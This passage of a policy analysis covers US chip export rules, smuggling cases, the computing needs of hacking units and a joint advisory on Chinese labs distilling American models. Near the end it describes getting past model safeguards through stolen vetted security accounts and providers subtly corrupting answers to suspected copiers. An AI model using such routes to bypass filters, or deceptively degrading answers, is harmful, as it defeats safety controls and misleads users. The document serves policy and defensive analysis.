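"Knowledge" has its usual EAR meaning, which includes awareness of a high probability. The test also applies after the original sale. Suppose a German data centre buys 2,000 H200s, which have the same TPP as the H100, for local customers. The seller needs no licence if it has no reason to expect anything else. If the data centre's operator rents 1,000 of the chips, with a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, to a company in Shanghai a year later, the operator needs a licence itself.

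Morrison Foerster points out that the operator could not avoid the rule by building the chips into a German-made server, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply. Splitting the customer between two sites would not help either if the sites share work as one system, because the rule counts linked data centres together. It is less clear how to count several small Chinese tenants, so a cautious operator would add them up.

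Data centres that already served such customers on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, so the threshold could still change.

#### Five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. This licence requirement may do more against smuggling than the rule on data centres, because it doesn't depend on what the seller knows. An exporter deceived by a front company in Bangkok would still have to apply, and officials could then ask who the buyer was.

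### What fits under the threshold

BIS names "coordinated cyber-espionage" among the dangers that justify the rule. But the rule limits the amount of computing power, and a hacking unit with a finished model needs very little of it.

An open-weight model with 753 billion parameters, which is within the range of the leading Chinese models, takes up about 753 gigabytes when stored at one byte per parameter. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a single server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. That leaves about 375 gigabytes for the text the model is working on.

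| Use | Chips | TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server running the model | 8 | 127,000 | 1.1% |
| 94 such servers | 752 | 11.9 million | 99% |
| All the chips Megaspeed reportedly imported, if they were H100s | 136,000 | 2.15 billion | About 180 times the threshold |

One server could do a fair amount of hacking. In The Last Ones, the simulated company network, a model can use 100 million tokens per attempt. A server that handled 5,000 tokens a second, including both input and output, could make about four full attempts a day. At the same assumed speed, 94 servers could make about 400 and stay below the threshold. The rule would therefore inconvenience only an exceptionally large hacking operation, which could get around it by using several unconnected data centres.

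Training is different because the chips have to work closely together for months. At 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, 758 H100s do about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure in both the abandoned American control and the Chinese draft, would take them more than ten years.

Smaller training runs remain possible. DeepSeek's technical report for V3, a model from December 2024, gives a training total of about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. At that rate, 758 chips would finish the same training in about five months. Adapting a downloaded model to a contractor's own methods would normally take far less computing.

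Other controls still apply below the threshold. Selling even one advanced chip to a company headquartered in China requires a licence, and an American who knowingly provides a service to Chinese military intelligence needs one too. But a data centre probably does not need a licence under the EAR to rent a single server to a contractor for the Ministry of State Security, so whether the contractor gets the server depends on how carefully the data centre checks its customers.

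The contractor may not need to rent abroad. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began case-by-case review of sales to China of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, including the H200 (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the government allowed the sales (*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, 2026). That many chips would fill 5,000 servers.

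### Smuggled chips and the Megaspeed case

Grunewald also estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips provide almost half of China's AI computing power. The case of Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company with close ties to China, involves both smuggling and remote access.

From 2023 to November 2025, Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. It installed servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal as long as neither Megaspeed nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. The new rule would require a licence for rentals on that scale.

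The evidence that Megaspeed also smuggled chips is weaker. In late 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips, but not the other 50,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had accounted for "substantially" all of the chips by visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Even a complete count would show only where the chips were on the day of the visit, and chips in a warehouse are easier to move than chips in a working data centre.

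Two people who know a senior Megaspeed executive told The Information that the executive had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion in shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. Some of these may be the same chips that Megaspeed imported. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. That total is close to the sum of $4.6 billion and $7.5 billion, so it may count some chips twice.

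American officials suspect the executive of working for Chinese intelligence, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputes. Huang resigned in November after reports of a relationship between the two and returned less than two weeks later. The affair's effect on enforcement is more relevant to the rule. When Singapore detained the executive, Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce Department officials investigating Megaspeed, and the Justice Department then took over the investigation. Huang had long said there was no evidence of smuggling, but at a Senate hearing on 3 December he testified that he now believes it happens, PBS News reported.

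Other cases suggest a wider trade. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok company in that case reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Running them would take over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred. Chinese financing filings indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, though Moonshot disputes the filings. Grunewald observes that in most of these cases a little-known company orders far more chips than its business could plausibly use. Export officials can check for such orders before a shipment leaves.

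Trade statistics also suggest that restricted servers reach China through third countries. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. China counts imports by country of manufacture, while Taiwan counts exports by shipping destination, so the gap includes servers that passed through a third country. Many of these could be ordinary servers that need no licence, but those that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, far too high for ordinary servers.

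SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The firm sells the data behind this estimate, and outsiders can check the trade figures more easily than the total. Each H100, with its share of cooling and other equipment, uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly a million chips. If enforcement removed 99 per cent of them, the remaining 10,000 or so would still fill about 1,250 eight-chip servers, and hacking units could operate with a tiny fraction of those.

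### Whether the rule will work

The rule has already had some commercial effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have paused related loans. Chinese developers may have trouble replacing this capacity. In the interview *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), The Information's Asia bureau chief discusses why DeepSeek and Moonshot have money for more computing power than they can get.

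John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). But the rule leaves a large loophole, because Chinese companies can still use Nvidia chips in data centres in the United States. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* that the Commerce Department has allowed this under both Presidents Biden and Trump. The rule applies when someone exports chips or transfers them abroad, so it does not cover chips that stay in American data centres. A Chinese developer that loses access to 1,000 H200s in Malaysia could therefore look for replacements in Texas.

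This loophole hinders efforts to catch hackers less than it might seem to, because American investigators can get a court order for a Texan data centre's records. But it could undo much of the rule's effect in slowing Chinese developers. The Remote Access Security Act, the bill that would let BIS regulate remote use, could close the loophole.

SemiAnalysis, which supports some restrictions, warned a few days before the rule came out that badly designed ones would harm American interests. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) thought new legislation was likely. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them robustly, and predicts something in between. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's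 *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). BIS must now enforce it, and can grant licences that weaken it.

If the rule works, it will mostly help defenders by delaying the next Chinese model. A developer that lost half its computing power would need six months for a training run that now takes three, unless it moved chips from serving customers to training. The delay could give defenders useful time to patch software before a stronger open-weight model appears. The rule would not restrict access to GLM-5.3, whose weights are already public.

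### Distillation

A developer short of chips has more reason to use distillation, which reduces the amount of training it has to do. It sends a large number of questions to a stronger "teacher" model, saves the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own "student" model on the rest. During training, the student's weights change so that it becomes more likely to produce each successive token of the teacher's answer. In mathematical terms, training reduces

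−Σ log p(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>),

where x is the question, y<sub>t</sub> is the next token of the teacher's answer and p is the probability the student gives it. The student's developer never needs the teacher's weights. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful, because the student can learn the intermediate steps as well as the result.

#### The joint advisory

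On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their paper, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the campaigns have involved billions of tokens since late 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of them. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it significantly shortens development and cuts its cost.

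According to the advisory, the companies reached the models through ordinary APIs, cloud providers, services that combine many models, and resellers known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers.

The broad accusation is credible, since American developers had described similar activity, but some details conflict. The advisory says that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. It includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek first published V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. It may have used the newer American models for later versions, but then the advisory's dates are wrong. An official who relies on the advisory in a licensing decision should ask the agencies for the underlying records.

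#### How much hacking ability it can copy

The advisory does not establish that anyone copied hacking ability. The skills it lists for DeepSeek and Moonshot include software engineering, mathematics, legal work and tool use, but not hacking. Software engineering and tool use are still relevant, because a model that is better at both is a better starting point for training in hacking.

The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Because of the June order, Moonshot had at most a few weeks to collect this data before American and British evaluators tested Kimi K3 in July. Fable 5 also blocked many hacking requests. Kimi K3 did not complete a single browser exploit in the evaluators' tests. If the agencies are right about the data, training on it did not give Kimi K3 Fable 5's most dangerous skill, although longer access or fewer safeguards might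 have.

The cause of GLM-5.3's improvement is harder to identify. According to the advisory, by mid-2026 Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, which can write real browser exploits. But Zhipu also trained GLM-5.3 directly on finding flaws, so either method, or both, could explain the improvement. To separate their effects, researchers would need to train two copies of the same model, one with GPT-5.5's answers and one without, and compare the exploits they write. No public comparison of this kind exists for any of the six companies.

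#### Countermeasures

The agencies recommend that American companies look for signs of copying, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage or a single subscription with as much traffic as a large business. They also want model providers, cloud companies and resellers to compare records, because the copiers spread their requests across many services and switch automatically when one blocks them.

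Another recommendation is to subtly alter the answers sent to suspected copiers so that the data is less useful for training. The advisory reports that the Chinese companies already check the quality of answers to detect such changes. Altered answers could also harm honest customers whom the provider has wrongly flagged. For example, a security engineer may install a subtly wrong patch without noticing, whereas they could work around a refusal.

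Monitoring for high-volume use works best against companies that want to copy a model's general abilities. Copying a narrower skill may take far fewer answers, so a provider should not assume that a small account is harmless. In the 2025 study *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini, and it beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27 per cent. The Qwen model was already good at mathematics, however, and the study did not test hacking.

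For hacking, the accounts most worth watching are those of vetted security customers. They give access to models that answer questions refused to ordinary accounts, so someone copying outputs could steal or rent one of these accounts and collect the material that Fable 5's filters were meant to withhold.
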